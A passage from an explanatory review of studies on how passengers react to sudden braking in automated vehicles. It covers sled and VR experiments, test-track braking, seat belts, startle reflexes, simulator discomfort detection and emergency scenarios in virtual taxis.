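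Another possible explanation is posture, since volunteers reached for icons in the virtual car and some may have leaned forward to do so. *Occupant Dynamics During Crash Avoidance Maneuvers* (Reed, Ebert and colleagues, 2021) found that passengers in real cars moved less when they were already leaning forward as braking began, although their heads ended up further forward. Rajinovic and colleagues themselves suggest that the tasks may have made people tense their muscles, but they did not record muscle activity and so could not check.

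### How convincing was the virtual car?

After the trials, volunteers rated their sense of presence, the feeling of being inside the virtual scene, from −4 to 4. General presence averaged 1.6 among the 16 people new to VR and 1.4 among the 11 who had used it before. Involvement averaged 0.9 and 0.4 in the two groups, and spatial presence 0.7 and 0.5. Both groups rated realism slightly below zero. The volunteers felt somewhat present in the virtual car but not fully immersed, and they did not find it very realistic.

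The tasks were also easy. On a workload scale from 0 to 100, average mental demand was 37 for newcomers and 32 for experienced users. The only significant difference between the groups was in effort, which newcomers rated higher (29 against 14), but it would not remain significant after correction for testing six workload scales. Some volunteers may have finished their task before the sled moved and sat waiting for it, no longer distracted.

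More volunteers said the movement surprised them most during the phone call than during any other task. That was also their first task in the virtual car, so the novelty of the experience may have mattered more than the phone. Afterwards, 20 people said they felt happy, five surprised, one both and one sick, and all were willing to take part again. The ride was evidently tolerable, but these responses are weak evidence of how passengers react when they think they are about to crash.

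### Did virtual reality relax the tense volunteers?

Four volunteers went against the general trend. Their heads moved less than 100 millimetres in the countdown trial but further in the VR trials, where the movement was within the range of the other volunteers. Rajinovic and colleagues suggest that these four were tense at first and that VR relaxed them.

Part of the increase would probably have happened anyway, because of regression to the mean. Any single measurement combines a person's usual level with chance, such as how they happened to be sitting. People selected for a low first value include some who were low only that once, so the group's later average tends to rise even if nobody has changed. The expected later value is:

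later value = overall average + *r* × (first value − overall average)

Here *r* is the correlation between two trials, and the formula assumes the overall average and the spread stay the same. Suppose the overall average is 150 millimetres and *r* is 0.5. If a group averaged 80 millimetres in the first trial, its expected average in the next is 150 + 0.5 × (80 − 150) = 115 millimetres. Their heads would move 35 millimetres further on average even if nobody relaxed.

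In this example, regression closes only half the gap, while the four Graz volunteers seem to have closed all of it. Rajinovic and colleagues also cite an earlier Graz experiment without VR, in which three of six volunteers stayed below 100 millimetres throughout. This suggests that some people remain stiff from trial to trial, which would make regression weaker. Both observations support the idea of relaxation, but they are based on only four and three people, and the two experiments used different equipment and braking.

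Even if the volunteers did relax, VR may not have been the cause. They had already felt the sled move twice before the virtual car appeared, and knew that it was harmless. Starting half of them with the VR tasks and half with the view of the laboratory would have separated the effect of VR from that of practice. To deal with regression to the mean, the team could identify tense people from the countdown trial and measure their change from the second trial onwards, so that the unusually low first value is not the baseline.

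The headset added weight to the head and carried the markers, so volunteers wore it in every trial. Its weight cannot explain differences between trials, but it may have changed all the distances, which makes them a doubtful guide to how far the same people would move in a car without a headset.

### Passengers who did not know what was coming

An experiment at the University of Michigan came closer to actually surprising its passengers. Reed, Ebert and colleagues (2018), in *Passenger head kinematics in abrupt braking and lane change events*, took 87 adults around a test track in an ordinary car with a human driver. They told the passengers that the study was about the car's ride and handling, and taped a questionnaire to their thighs for them to read. The driver then braked at about 1 g from 56 km/h. Within about five minutes the passengers also went through a sharp turn, a sudden lane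 change and a second hard stop.

The deception worked. *Passenger Response to Abrupt Evasive Maneuvers*, an account of the same experiment by Toyota, which took part in it, reports that nearly all passengers looked surprised on video during the first stop. Their heads moved forward by an average of 135 millimetres in the first stop and 115 millimetres in the second, and 69 percent of passengers moved less the second time.

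Surprise therefore seems to increase head movement only slightly. The difference of 20 millimetres was about a third of the standard deviation between people in the first stop (62 millimetres). Hu, Park and colleagues (2019) presented the same data in *Measuring and Modeling Occupant Responses During Abrupt Vehicle Maneuvers* and concluded that surprise had no strong systematic effect. Age and body mass index together explained less than a quarter of the variation between people.

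The 2021 study by Reed and colleagues repeated the comparison with 12 people who each rode in three vehicles:

| Vehicle and passengers | Average excursion, first stop | Average excursion, second stop |
|---|---|---|
| Car, 87 people (2018) | 135 mm | 115 mm |
| Minivan, 12 people (2021) | 162 mm | 133 mm |
| Car, same 12 people | 112 mm | 93 mm |
| Pickup truck, same 12 people | 176 mm | 120 mm |

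The drop from the first stop to the second appeared in every vehicle and was significant with all three combined. These passengers were no longer naive, since the "first" stop in a vehicle was on average their third hard stop. They may have needed to get used to each vehicle separately, or may have expected a second stop more than a first. The vehicle made a bigger difference than repetition. In the first stop, heads moved 64 millimetres further in the pickup than in the car, and the researchers did not find out why.

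People in cars without VR also moved less in stops after the first, so the Graz volunteers could have done the same on the sled whatever the headset displayed. The comparison is imperfect because the Michigan passengers did not expect their first stop, while the Graz volunteers heard a countdown to theirs.

How far the head moves is also a poor measure of fright. Nearly all of the 87 passengers looked surprised, but their heads moved between 0 and 280 millimetres. A frightened passenger who braces firmly may move less than a calm one who lets the belt catch them.

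### Bracing, belts and seats

Passengers have no steering wheel to push against, but they can resist braking with their legs. Reed and colleagues describe an experiment by Morris and Cross (2005) with 49 front-seat passengers, in which being able to brace with the legs strongly affected how people moved. In the 2021 Michigan tests, with another 90 passengers, heads moved further when people had their feet flat and pulled back than when they rested on their heels with their feet forward. A passenger with their feet tucked under the seat may therefore appear to react more strongly to the same stop.

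Researchers disagree about how much passengers control their own movement. Reed and colleagues argue that passengers control most of it. They note that 1 g of braking loads the neck about as much as bending forward 90 degrees at the waist, which people do every day. They also note that many passengers looked up from the questionnaire when the car braked and then looked down again. This resembles an orienting response, which would move the head even without the braking force.

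Hwang and Kim favour the seat belt as an explanation, suggesting that it stopped people before their muscles could do much. In their tests with upright seats, men's and women's heads moved almost equally far, 227 and 233 millimetres, although the men were 21 centimetres taller on average. Individuals also differed relatively little, with a standard deviation of about 20 percent of the mean, compared with 46 percent in the first Michigan stop.

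The two positions are compatible if the belt limits how far people can move and people differ in how close they come to that limit. Hwang and Kim reduced the differences between their volunteers by recruiting people of similar build and telling them to keep their heads against the headrest and look ahead until the stop. The Michigan passengers varied widely in size and were reading. Muscles probably matter more in gentle braking, when the belt carries less of the load.

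A belt that tightens before braking reduces movement further. In Olafsdottir's experiment, a motor tightened the belt 0.2 seconds before the car braked at 1.1 g. On average, men's heads moved 66 millimetres less than with a normal belt, and women's 81 millimetres less. *Passenger muscle responses in lane change and lane change with braking maneuvers* (Ghaffari, Brolin and Pipkorn, 2019) compared the same two types of belt. According to Reed and colleagues, an earlier test of nine men by Ghaffari's group also found that the motorised belt significantly reduced movement.

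Using reduced head movement as a sign of calm can be misleading, because the belt's tug that holds a passenger back can also startle them. A car with such a belt may therefore reduce movement while increasing startle.

Automated vehicles may also let people recline, which changes how far the head moves. When Hwang and Kim tilted the seat back by a further 20 degrees, men's heads moved 371 millimetres and women's 282. The head travelled further because it started further back, but on average it reached furthest forward in the upright seat.

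### The newer Graz tests

In *Analysis of Occupant Motion in Pre-Crash AEB Manuevres* (AEB stands for automatic emergency braking), Klug and Gstrein (2024) used the Graz sled again, adding the muscle sensors that the first experiment lacked. Ten men and ten women wore VR headsets and listened to music while the sled moved in one of two ways. In the gentle version, the acceleration built up at 0.65 g per second, a rate based on a survey of real braking systems, and in the abrupt version it built up at 3 g per second. The half-sine movement of 2022 would have built up at no more than about 1.6 g per second.

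Each person completed 14 runs, including practice runs and three repetitions of each combination of movement and seat position. In the abrupt version, people's heads moved significantly further and the timing of their muscle responses was more consistent. The belt restrained people mainly in the abrupt version, which supports the idea that muscles do more to hold the body in place during gentle braking.

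In a seat with a raised cushion and a reclined back, volunteers slid down the backrest and their heads moved only a little. Hwang and Kim found the reverse in their reclined car seat, so backrest angle alone does not determine how far someone moves.

The muscles became active about 0.2 seconds later in the gentle version, possibly because they respond once the force reaches a certain level. If the acceleration builds up at a constant rate, it reaches 0.17 g after 0.06 seconds in the abrupt version and after 0.26 seconds in the gentle one, so a threshold of about 0.17 g would produce the observed delay. Klug and Gstrein did not test such a threshold, and muscles that respond to how quickly the acceleration changes could also react later to gentle braking.

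Everyone wore the headset and had the same distraction, so the new tests cannot show whether VR relaxes tense volunteers. The tests included measurements of muscle activity, so adding a few runs without VR would test this directly.

### Startle or posture control?

During braking, the muscles at the back of the neck and in the lower back stop the head and torso from falling forward. In Olafsdottir's passengers, these muscles worked at 14 to 36 percent of their maximum strength once the braking was steady, while most arm muscles stayed below 5 percent. This is the pattern expected from posture control, in which the effort lasts as long as the load and is greatest in the muscles that can resist it.

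Startle is harder to rule out in the first fraction of a second, because it uses some of the same muscles. In *Comparison of the reticulospinal drive to lumbar erector spinae muscles*, a loud sound activated the neck muscles after an average of 72 milliseconds and the lower back muscles after 105. The lower back responded in 70 percent of trials, more often than the neck. According to *Effects of asymmetrical postural demands on sternocleidomastoid reflex in the startReact paradigm* (2025), researchers commonly identify a true startle by activity in a large muscle at the front of the neck within about 120 milliseconds of a loud sound. The paper warns that this sign may mislead when the same muscle is helping to hold the head up, as it may be in a braking car.

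The muscle responses on the Graz sled are very unlikely to be mainly startle. Reliability is a better clue to this than timing, because startle is irregular and fades with repetition. In *Involvement of the reticulospinal system in the control of locomotion* (2026), loud sounds triggered startle in the neck in only 9 percent of trials. On the Graz sled, muscles failed to respond in only about 50 of 5,200 recordings, or 1 percent, even though each person went through 14 runs.

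The tightening belt is the clearest exception. In Olafsdottir's tests, women's muscles on average became active soon after the belt tightened, before the car had slowed much, while men's reacted little or not at all. One woman was extremely startled by the belt in every trial, even though all the volunteers had already been through 20 braking events in the driver's seat, 12 of them similar to those in the passenger seat.

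A startling sound may also speed up a deliberate movement. *The Effect of An Acoustic Startling Warning On Take-Over Reaction Time* (2020) describes a sled test in which people reached for a steering wheel as the seat moved sideways. With a loud sound beforehand, adults began to lift their hands after 161 milliseconds instead of 216, but teenagers were no faster. The participants knew which movement to make. A passenger with no wheel to reach for has no planned movement to speed up, so a horn during an emergency stop might make them jump without helping them brace.

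Computer models also support posture control as the main explanation. Engineers build digital bodies whose muscles pull harder as the head or torso moves further from its starting position. According to *Development of a shoulder muscle feedback controller for human body models* (2026), models with active muscle control can predict how passengers move during braking and steering. These models show that such corrections can account for most of the movement, but they cannot rule out a brief startle at the beginning, which might change the muscle signal for a tenth of a second and barely alter how far the head travels.

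## The Chemnitz simulator: late braking behind a truck

Beggiato, Hartwich and Krems (2018), in *Using Smartbands, Pupillometry and Body Motion to Detect Discomfort in Automated Driving*, recorded 40 people in a simulator at Chemnitz University of Technology in Germany as their car drove up behind a truck and braked at the last moment. The passengers watched this happen but felt no force, unlike the Graz volunteers, who felt a jolt while they were busy with phone calls and games.

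The experiment was part of a project that ran from 2017 to 2019 with funding from the German research ministry. According to TU Chemnitz's *KomfoPilot* page, the project aimed to develop a car that detects discomfort and responds to it, for instance by leaving a larger gap to the vehicle ahead. The researchers therefore studied discomfort, which is broader than fright and can build up slowly.

### The approach

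Twenty-one participants were between 25 and 45 years old, and 19 were over 65. The paper reports the two groups' results together. Participants sat in the driver's seat of a static simulator whose pedals and steering wheel did nothing, and watched a prerecorded three-minute drive along a straight country road. The car, travelling at 100 km/h, approached a white truck travelling at 80 km/h. It began to brake 9 metres behind the truck and came within 4.2 metres of it, then dropped back to 100 metres and approached again. Each participant experienced three approaches, and three more about two months later.

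Time to contact is the time until two vehicles touch if neither changes speed. The car was closing at 20 km/h, or 5.56 metres per second, so when it began to brake:

time to contact = gap / closing speed = 9 / 5.56 ≈ 1.6 seconds

The reported minimum time to contact is 1.1 seconds, so braking must have started gently. If the car had slowed at a constant rate from 9 metres, it would have needed only 0.33 g, and the time to contact would have stayed at about 1.6 seconds. A simple reconstruction that fits the reported figures is that the car kept closing at full speed for another half a second, until the gap was 6.1 metres, and then braked at about 0.8 g. *Predicting Individual Discomfort in Autonomous Driving* (Todorovikj, Kettner and colleagues, 2022) gives the approach speed as about 102 km/h, which lowers the time to contact at the start of braking to 1.5 seconds, still well above the minimum.

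The truck was in plain view for the roughly 16 seconds the car took to close the gap from 100 metres to 9. Braking ended a danger that passengers could already see, whereas in most emergency stops the braking is the first thing they notice.

### Reporting discomfort with a lever

Participants pressed a lever on a handset further the more uncomfortable they felt, and the simulator recorded the lever's position 60 times a second. Unlike a questionnaire after the ride, this kind of rating does not depend on memory. It also shows when discomfort starts and ends, so researchers can match those times to physiological signals.

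People pressed the lever in 208 of the 240 approaches, for about eight seconds on average. Beggiato and colleagues compared each press with the ten seconds before and the ten seconds after. They counted every press, however light, and left out the 32 approaches without one. Their results therefore describe what happens when people report discomfort, rather than how people react to late braking in general.

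Because presses differed in length, the team rescaled each one to run from 100 to 200 percent on a scale from 0 to 300 percent. The first 100 percent covers the 10 seconds before the press, and the last 100 percent covers the 10 seconds after it. The 150 percent mark is always the midpoint of the press, which is one second into a two-second press and ten seconds into a twenty-second press.

This gives every report of discomfort equal weight but makes the timing less precise. A skin response that begins three seconds after someone presses the lever would fall within a long press but after a short one had ended. Leaving out the six presses that lasted more than 20 seconds did not change the results, so very long presses seem to have had little effect on them.

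### What changed in the body

| Measure | Presses analysed | During the press | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pupil size, corrected for light | 65 | Increased | Fell steadily, clearly smaller after about 5 s |
| Blinks per second | 67 | Fell from 0.25 to 0.17 | Rose to 0.37 |
| Heart rate | 206 | Fell, lowest from about the midpoint | Stayed low for about 5 s, then recovered |
| Heart rate variability (RMSSD) | 202 | Fell | Rose again |
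| Skin conductance level | 203 | Almost no change | Almost no change |
| Shoulder position | 114 | Moved back | Returned |
| Pressure on the seat back | 202 | Increased | Decreased |

The eye measurements come from far fewer presses than the other measurements, because ten people wore glasses and could not use the eye tracker, and nobody used it in the second session.

Most of the results are curves of z-scores, which Beggiato and colleagues calculated separately for each press and the time around it. The curves show when a signal rose or fell, but not by how many millimetres or beats a minute. The team treated two points on a curve as different if their 95 percent confidence intervals did not overlap, and did not correct for the large number of points. They also calculated the intervals as if up to six presses by one person came from different people, which makes the averages look more certain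 than they are.

Blinks are the only measure with a standard effect size, a partial eta squared of 0.285. The difference between the three periods accounted for 28.5 percent of the variation that remained after removing stable differences between presses. The effect is large on average but hard to see in a single approach, because at the rates in the table, a passenger blinks 1.3 times in an average press instead of 1.9. The extra blinks afterwards suggest that people put off blinking until the truck was further away.

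The fall in heart rate surprised the team, who had expected stress to raise it. They suggest that the heart slows when a person prepares to act. The fall in heart rate variability was statistically clear (χ² = 40.05, p < 0.001) but inconsistent from one press to the next. Kendall's W, which runs from 0 for no agreement to 1 for the same pattern every time, can be worked out from the published figures:

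*W* = χ² / [presses × (periods − 1)] = 40.05 / (202 × 2) ≈ 0.10

Heart rate and RMSSD fell together, which is odd because a slower heart usually beats less evenly. This may be because people held still while they watched the truck, which would have reduced the wristband timing errors that inflate RMSSD.

The movement into the seat is easier to interpret. Because the simulator did not move, participants must have leaned away from the truck themselves. In a real braking car, a sensor in the seat back might have recorded less pressure instead of more.

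### Correcting the pupils for light

To correct for the effect of the white truck's brightness on pupil size, the team used video from a forward-facing camera in the eye-tracking glasses. They calculated the average brightness of each frame, converted these averages to z-scores over the whole drive and subtracted them from the z-scores for pupil size. The pupils still widened after this correction, though less than in the uncorrected data.

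Subtraction is a strange choice, because pupils narrow in bright light. Suppose the threat widens the pupil by 1 standard deviation and the bright truck narrows it by 0.4. The eye tracker then records a widening of 0.6. Adding 0.4 removes the effect of light and gives the threat's effect of 1, while subtracting 0.4 leaves 0.2.

If the team calculated the correction as described, the widening must have shrunk because the scene became brighter, and the true reaction was probably larger than the published one. If they reversed the sign, the scene must have become darker, and the correction removed some widening caused by the change in light. The pupils widened in either case, so light alone is unlikely to explain the reaction.

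The size of the correction is also uncertain. It assumes that a change of one standard deviation in brightness changes pupil size by one standard deviation, but the real relationship is curved. Cameras also adjust to light automatically, so a video can show a smaller change in brightness than the eyes receive. A safer method would measure how each person's pupils respond to brightness during calm stretches of the drive and base the correction on that.

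### Removing artefacts

Eye trackers often mismeasure the pupil as the eyelid closes and opens. Beggiato and colleagues smoothed these errors by averaging each reading with those up to 0.3 seconds before and after it.

Even resting a hand on a knee changed the skin conductance reading, so the team used the wristband's motion sensors to find periods of strong movement and discarded the skin conductance data from them. This removes false responses, but it also discards data from the moments when a startled passenger is most likely to move. Skin conductance also rose throughout the drive, probably because people became warm, so the team fitted a straight line to each recording and subtracted it. This could also have removed part of any real response that rose slowly and lasted until the end of the recording.

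Later studies with the same wristband used stricter rules for excluding intervals between heartbeats. *Discomfort detection during automated driving using temporal transformers*, published by a Chemnitz group in 2025, excludes intervals shorter than 400 milliseconds (150 beats a minute) or longer than 1,500 milliseconds (40 beats a minute). *An Integrated Model for User State Detection of Subjective Discomfort* (2021) also excludes an interval if heart rate appears to jump by more than 30 beats a minute from one beat to the next.

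The two rules catch different errors. If the band misses one beat when beats are 800 milliseconds apart, it records a gap of 1,600 milliseconds, which the first rule removes because it is over the limit. If beats are 700 milliseconds apart, the gap is 1,400 milliseconds and within the limit, but the second rule removes it because heart rate appears to drop from 86 to 43 beats a minute.

### What limits the comparison with an emergency stop

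Participants had nothing to do except watch the road and use the lever. They did not know about the truck before the first drive, but by the second approach they could guess what would happen. The reactions may therefore reflect dread during a slow approach more than surprise at sudden braking.

People who are busy react less uniformly. *Typology of Behavioral and Emotional Reactions to Uncomfortable Automated Driving Operations* describes a 2024 Chemnitz simulator experiment in which 74 people answered emails on a laptop while their car drove fast towards a stationary truck at the end of a traffic jam. Nine percent never looked up, 15 percent glanced at the road with their hands still on the keyboard, and 30 percent stopped typing and watched. The remaining 46 percent took control of the car, which passengers of a fully automated vehicle may not be able to do.

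The lever further complicates the 2018 results. If the heart slows before people act, it might slow before they press the lever even when they are comfortable. Rating discomfort also takes attention, which can widen the pupils and reduce blinking. The team could have checked this by asking people to press the lever at a signal during calm parts of the drive. The lever is less likely to explain the backward lean.

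The project deliberately chose a consumer wristband, the Microsoft Band 2, to see what such devices could do. The band measured skin conductance at the wrist, and its readings depended on how tightly people wore it. As in Ulm, a flat curve is therefore weak evidence that people were calm.

The choice of measure may also matter. The team analysed the slowly changing level of skin conductance, not the brief responses on top of it. In a doctoral thesis on automated driving, Radhakrishnan found that the brief responses better tracked short-term changes in drivers' workload. Following another vehicle closely was one of the things that seemed to raise that workload.

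### Did people get used to the truck?

Beggiato and colleagues looked for habituation within each three-minute drive and across the two-month gap. They reported "small to almost no effects" but gave no figures, and they analysed all six approaches together.

A later paper, *Multi-camera Face Tracking for Estimating User's Discomfort with Automated Vehicle Operations* (Beggiato, Rauh and Krems, 2021), gives some reason for doubt. It reports 94 presses in 120 approaches by the original 40 participants, probably from the second session, when the team tested its face cameras. If so, the first session had 114 presses, and the share of approaches with a press dropped from 95 to 78 percent between sessions.

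This need not be habituation, because groups evidently differ in how readily they press the lever. The 2021 paper adds 41 new participants who saw the same drive, and they pressed it in 98 of 123 approaches (80 percent). In the combined data from all 81 people, heads again moved back and eyes stayed open during the approach, and some facial expressions also changed. This supports the earlier findings on posture and blinking, but it is not an independent replication because about half of the participants were the same.

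Beggiato, Hollander and colleagues (2026), in *Long-Term One-Year Stability of Discomfort Perception in Automated Driving*, tested 28 people twice, one year apart. Average ratings of an identical city drive hardly changed. The team made the truck drive more threatening in the second year, and people reported much more discomfort. The car came within 2.7 metres of the truck, with a minimum time to contact of 0.84 seconds, compared with 9.2 metres and 1.84 seconds in the first year.

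People who gave high ratings in the first year tended to do so again a year later. The rank correlation between the two years was 0.82 for the truck drives and 0.71 for the city drives, where 1 would mean an unchanged order. This consistency may partly reflect how people use the lever, since some press hard at everything and others hardly use it. Four of the 28 did not press it at all in the first truck drive. A single ride a year earlier evidently does little to reduce discomfort, but regular passengers might still get used to late braking.

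### How well can a car detect discomfort?

In *Comparison of a Logistic and SVM Model to Detect Discomfort*, Dommel, Pichler and Beggiato (2021) used heart rate, pupil size and blinking to predict when 20 participants would press the lever during the truck approaches. The logistic model did slightly better than the more complex support vector machine (SVM). *An Integrated Model for User State Detection of Subjective Discomfort* reports an accuracy of around 72 percent for both.

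In *Detection of Discomfort in Automated Driving via Stochastic Approximation*, Kretzschmar, Pichler and Beggiato (2022) added head position and tried several ways of training a model. Their model grouped similar moments, labelled each group comfortable or uncomfortable, and gave each new moment the label of the nearest group. Accuracy is the share of all moments that the model labelled correctly. Precision is the share of moments labelled uncomfortable that really were, and recall is the share of uncomfortable moments that the model labelled as such.

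| Training data | Tested on | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same person, first approach | Second approach | 75% | 43% | 28% |
| Same person, first two approaches | Third approach | 61% | 30% | 54% |
| Other people, whole drive | Whole drive | 67% | 27% | 64% |
| Other people, same approach | That approach | 60–65% | 27–35% | 73–78% |

The accuracy figures are less impressive than they look. Three presses of 7.7 seconds take up 23 seconds of a three-minute drive, or 13 percent, so a program that never raised an alarm would be right about 87 percent of the time. The program trained on other people's whole drives was right only 67 percent of the time, and 73 percent of its alarms were false. That is better than chance, since about 87 percent of alarms raised at random moments would be false, but a car that slowed down at every alarm would mostly do so unnecessarily.

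Training a model on a person's own earlier approaches worked no better, even though the approaches were identical. Kretzschmar and colleagues ask whether time and experience had changed how people felt, but that is hard to reconcile with the finding of almost no habituation. They also had very little data on each person.

Todorovikj and colleagues predicted the lever ratings of 38 of the original participants from earlier ratings alone, without body signals. For each person, they found the 11 people whose earlier ratings were most similar and averaged those people's next ratings. The typical error was 0.114 on a scale from 0 to 1, a modest improvement on the 0.136 from averaging everyone else. The error fell from 0.134 in the first approach to 0.096 in the sixth. A car could use this method only if its passengers had already rated some rides.

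Results from more varied drives look better, but the tests were easier in some respects. *An Integrated Model for User State Detection of Subjective Discomfort* reports a precision of up to 80 percent for 50 people on a simulated city ride. The paper evaluates its models by R², the share of variation in the ratings that a model explains, so this figure is probably not comparable with the 27 percent above. The researchers also took 60 readings a second and assigned individual readings at random to training or testing. For about nine in ten test readings, the training data would therefore have included an almost identical reading taken immediately before or after.

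*Discomfort detection during automated driving using temporal transformers* (2025) tested its model on 16 people whose data it had not used for training. The model combined signals from the body, the car and the traffic, and reached an R² of 0.62 when predicting a test participant's discomfort ratings one reading ahead. The researchers excluded 20 of their 100 participants from the analysis. Nine of those 20 had never reported discomfort, so the test could not show how often the model would raise false alarms for passengers who stay comfortable throughout.

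The car's acceleration was the model's most important input, with a weight of 22 percent. Everyone took the same prerecorded ride, so acceleration and steering could indicate the car's position on the route. The model could then have predicted discomfort from where most people feel uncomfortable, using little information about the individual passenger. Comparing its predictions with the average rating at each point of the route would show how much the body signals add.

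## Voices and faces: virtual taxi emergencies at Loughborough and simulator rides at Delft

A wristband can suggest that a passenger is aroused, but not whether they are frightened, amused or annoyed. Their voice and face might show which. Researchers at Loughborough University in England put people into virtual taxis together, where they could talk during emergencies. A team from Delft University of Technology in the Netherlands and Siemens filmed people's faces while a simulated car braked for a pedestrian.

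### Emergencies in a shared taxi

The UK Department for Transport funded the Loughborough study to learn what passengers of driverless taxis need in an emergency. The full results are in the department's *Performing tasks in automated passenger services during emergencies* (2025), and the university publicised them in February 2026. According to Loughborough University's *Researchers use virtual reality to understand how people respond when self-driving taxis*, 81 adults and 10 children aged 8 to 17 took part. They had a range of characteristics protected by the Equality Act 2010, such as disability and religion. Participants wore VR headsets and sat together in the virtual taxi as avatars.

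Research Live's *‘We would have missed so much’*, an account of a talk by the project director Clare Mutzenich, lists six scenarios: a fire, a flood, a collision, a passenger falling ill, a pedestrian trying to get in, and the taxi getting lost. Advocacy groups helped choose them. Participants filled in questionnaires before and after the scenarios and joined focus groups. A moderator was present in person and virtually, and the sessions could be paused at any time.

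None of these accounts mentions sudden braking. The closest scenario is the collision, which the researchers describe in Tech Briefs' *Rethinking Passenger Safety in Driverless Taxis* as being hit from behind and then dealing with the aftermath. In a real taxi, such a collision would push the seat forward into the passenger's back, the reverse of what happens in braking. The taxi may also have stopped in other scenarios, such as the flood, but the researchers do not describe how. Their study is better evidence of how people cope once something has gone wrong than of how they react in the first seconds of an emergency stop.

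### What the taxi passengers said and did

Above all, participants wanted to be able to contact a human. The researchers told Tech Briefs that people with impaired vision needed spoken guidance, while people with impaired hearing needed captions and visual prompts. Neurodivergent participants found it very hard to think clearly during the emergency and needed calm, structured instructions. Loughborough University's *How passengers respond to self-driving taxi emergencies* describes a chain of decisions in which passengers recognise the danger, judge the risk, communicate with the system and recover.

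How safe people felt also mattered. Loughborough University reports that gender, age, disability and other characteristics influenced how confidently passengers could act or seek help, but does not give the size of these differences. Even if it did, comparisons between adults and children would be imprecise because there were only 10 children. If 3 of them had frozen during the fire, for example, the 95 percent confidence interval for the true share of children who freeze would run from 7 to 65 percent.

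People in the same taxi also influence one another. If one of them screams, the others may react to the scream rather than to the fire. Statisticians allow for this by calculating an effective number of participants:

effective number = participants / [1 + (group size − 1) × *r*]

*r* measures how much more alike people in the same taxi are than people in different taxis. With groups of four and an *r* of 0.3, 91 people would provide about as much information as 48 people who rode separately (91 / 1.9 ≈ 48).

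Mutzenich was particularly interested in people who froze or hesitated, and told Research Live that VR captures moments that participants would not remember or mention later. This is an advantage over asking people what they would do, but stillness is hard to interpret. A person may stop moving because they are frightened, are listening to someone else, do not know how to use the virtual controls or expect the moderator to help. Heart rate might help to separate these explanations, but none of the accounts mentions wearable sensors.

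The headsets made some people feel motion sick and were difficult to wear with some religious headwear. The team let people skip scenarios, which makes participation easier but could bias comparisons between scenarios if the most anxious people avoided the most frightening ones.

### What speech can show

A microphone is cheap and does not touch the passenger. The simplest measure from its recording is the delay between the start of braking and the passenger's first utterance. A gasp can come in well under a second, while a question takes longer because the passenger has to notice what happened and put it into words.

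Passengers who stay silent have no delay to measure, and leaving them out of the average can reverse the result. Suppose ten people ride without a warning, and five of them speak, each after one second. Ten others hear a warning sound, and five of them also speak after one second, and another four after four seconds. The average delay is 1 second in the first group and (5 × 1 + 4 × 4) / 9 ≈ 2.3 seconds in the second. The second group seems slower, although just as many people spoke within the first second and more spoke overall. Researchers can avoid this by reporting the share of passengers who have spoken by each moment.

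The words themselves help to separate reactions that look alike in skin conductance. "Whoa!" suggests surprise, whereas "Why did it stop?" suggests that the passenger is looking for the cause. In the Ulm ride, participants talked about the cyclist, so they had probably found it. Two people should sort the utterances into such categories independently, and Cohen's kappa then measures how far they agree beyond chance:

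kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If they agree on 85 percent of utterances and would agree on 60 percent by chance, kappa is 0.25 / 0.40 ≈ 0.63. A kappa of 1 would mean perfect agreement.

It also matters whom the passenger addresses, because a passenger who asks the car for an explanation needs something different from one who asks a companion if they are hurt. "Why did you stop?" is probably addressed to the car, and "Why did it stop?" to a companion. Head direction can help settle doubtful cases.

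Pitch and loudness usually rise with arousal. Pitch depends on how many times a second the vocal folds vibrate, and voices differ so much that researchers often express changes in semitones, the steps between neighbouring keys on a piano:

change in semitones = 12 × log₂(pitch after / pitch before)

A rise in pitch from 200 to 240 vibrations a second is 12 × log₂(1.2) ≈ 3.2 semitones, and so is a rise from 120 to 144. Like skin conductance, a higher pitch does not distinguish fear from delight. It may not even indicate arousal, because many English questions end on a rising pitch even when the speaker is calm.

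Loudness is less reliable in a moving car. In the Michigan tests, hard braking moved passengers' heads forward by 135 millimetres on average. If a dashboard microphone is 60 centimetres from the mouth, this movement shortens the distance to 46.5 centimetres and raises the recorded level by 20 × log₁₀(60 / 46.5) ≈ 2.2 decibels, even if the passenger speaks no louder. People also raise their voices over road noise, which stops when the car stops. A microphone worn on the head stays the same distance from the mouth, but it doesn't remove the effect of road noise on how loudly people speak.

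### What makes speech misleading

People who ride alone have less reason to speak, so their silence is weak evidence that they are calm. A companion encourages them to speak but also influences what they say. For example, once one passenger has asked what happened, the other may answer instead of asking the same question. In a group, the time until someone first speaks is therefore a better measure of the group's reaction than of each passenger's.

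Some researchers ask participants to think aloud, saying everything that goes through their minds. This gives a fuller account of what people notice, but it makes the delay before they speak almost meaningless because they are already talking when the car brakes. Thinking aloud also takes attention and may change how they react. Questions during the ride have a similar effect. The Loughborough team asked participants what they would do and what information they would need, so some of their remarks were answers to a researcher rather than spontaneous reactions to the emergency.

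Talking also disturbs other measurements. It changes breathing, which affects heart rate variability, and it moves the mouth, which can cause errors in software that detects facial expressions.

### The same braking with and without a pedestrian

Van Elburg, Gkentsidis and colleagues from Delft and Siemens (2025) tested facial expressions more directly in *Facial Emotion Recognition does not detect feeling unsafe in automated driving*. They recruited 32 people to ride in a moving simulator at Siemens in Leuven, Belgium. Participants watched the road on a wide screen, without a headset. The simulator reproduced motion recorded in a real car on an airfield, so participants felt the braking, unlike the passengers in Ulm and Chemnitz.

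The car drove straight ahead, took a right-hand bend and stopped at a stop sign. It drove either calmly or dynamically. In the dynamic style, it approached the stop faster and left less time before a possible collision. In half the rides, a pedestrian crossed at the sign. The pedestrian came into view while the car was still in the bend, so attentive passengers had some warning.

Each person took eight rides. The first two had no pedestrian, and the next two had one that nobody had mentioned. All four combinations then followed in random order. Before the last four rides, the researchers falsely told participants that the car might now hit a pedestrian, to stop them from assuming they were safe.

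Participants rated their comfort throughout each ride by turning a knob between 0 (extremely uncomfortable) and 10 (extremely comfortable). Comfort fell during the bend and the braking, and it fell more with the dynamic style. The pedestrian made no significant difference in the calm rides but doubled the loss of comfort in the dynamic ones.

This is useful evidence about braking because the forces were the same with and without the pedestrian. The only difference was that the car stood still for longer when someone was crossing. Van Elburg and colleagues conclude that passengers respond to the possible consequences of a failure to stop as well as to the motion. The false warning may have strengthened this effect by drawing attention to the pedestrian. But braking in time could also reassure people, and some participants said the calm stop for the pedestrian increased their trust.

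### Most faces stayed neutral

Van Elburg and colleagues analysed facial expressions only when a dynamically driven car braked for a pedestrian, because if faces reveal that passengers feel unsafe, they should do so then. Each person experienced this condition twice. A webcam took 30 images a second. One program found the eyes, nose and mouth in each image and cut out the face. A second program, DDAMFN++, compared the face with patterns learned from thousands of labelled photographs and gave a confidence score to a neutral expression and to each of six emotions.

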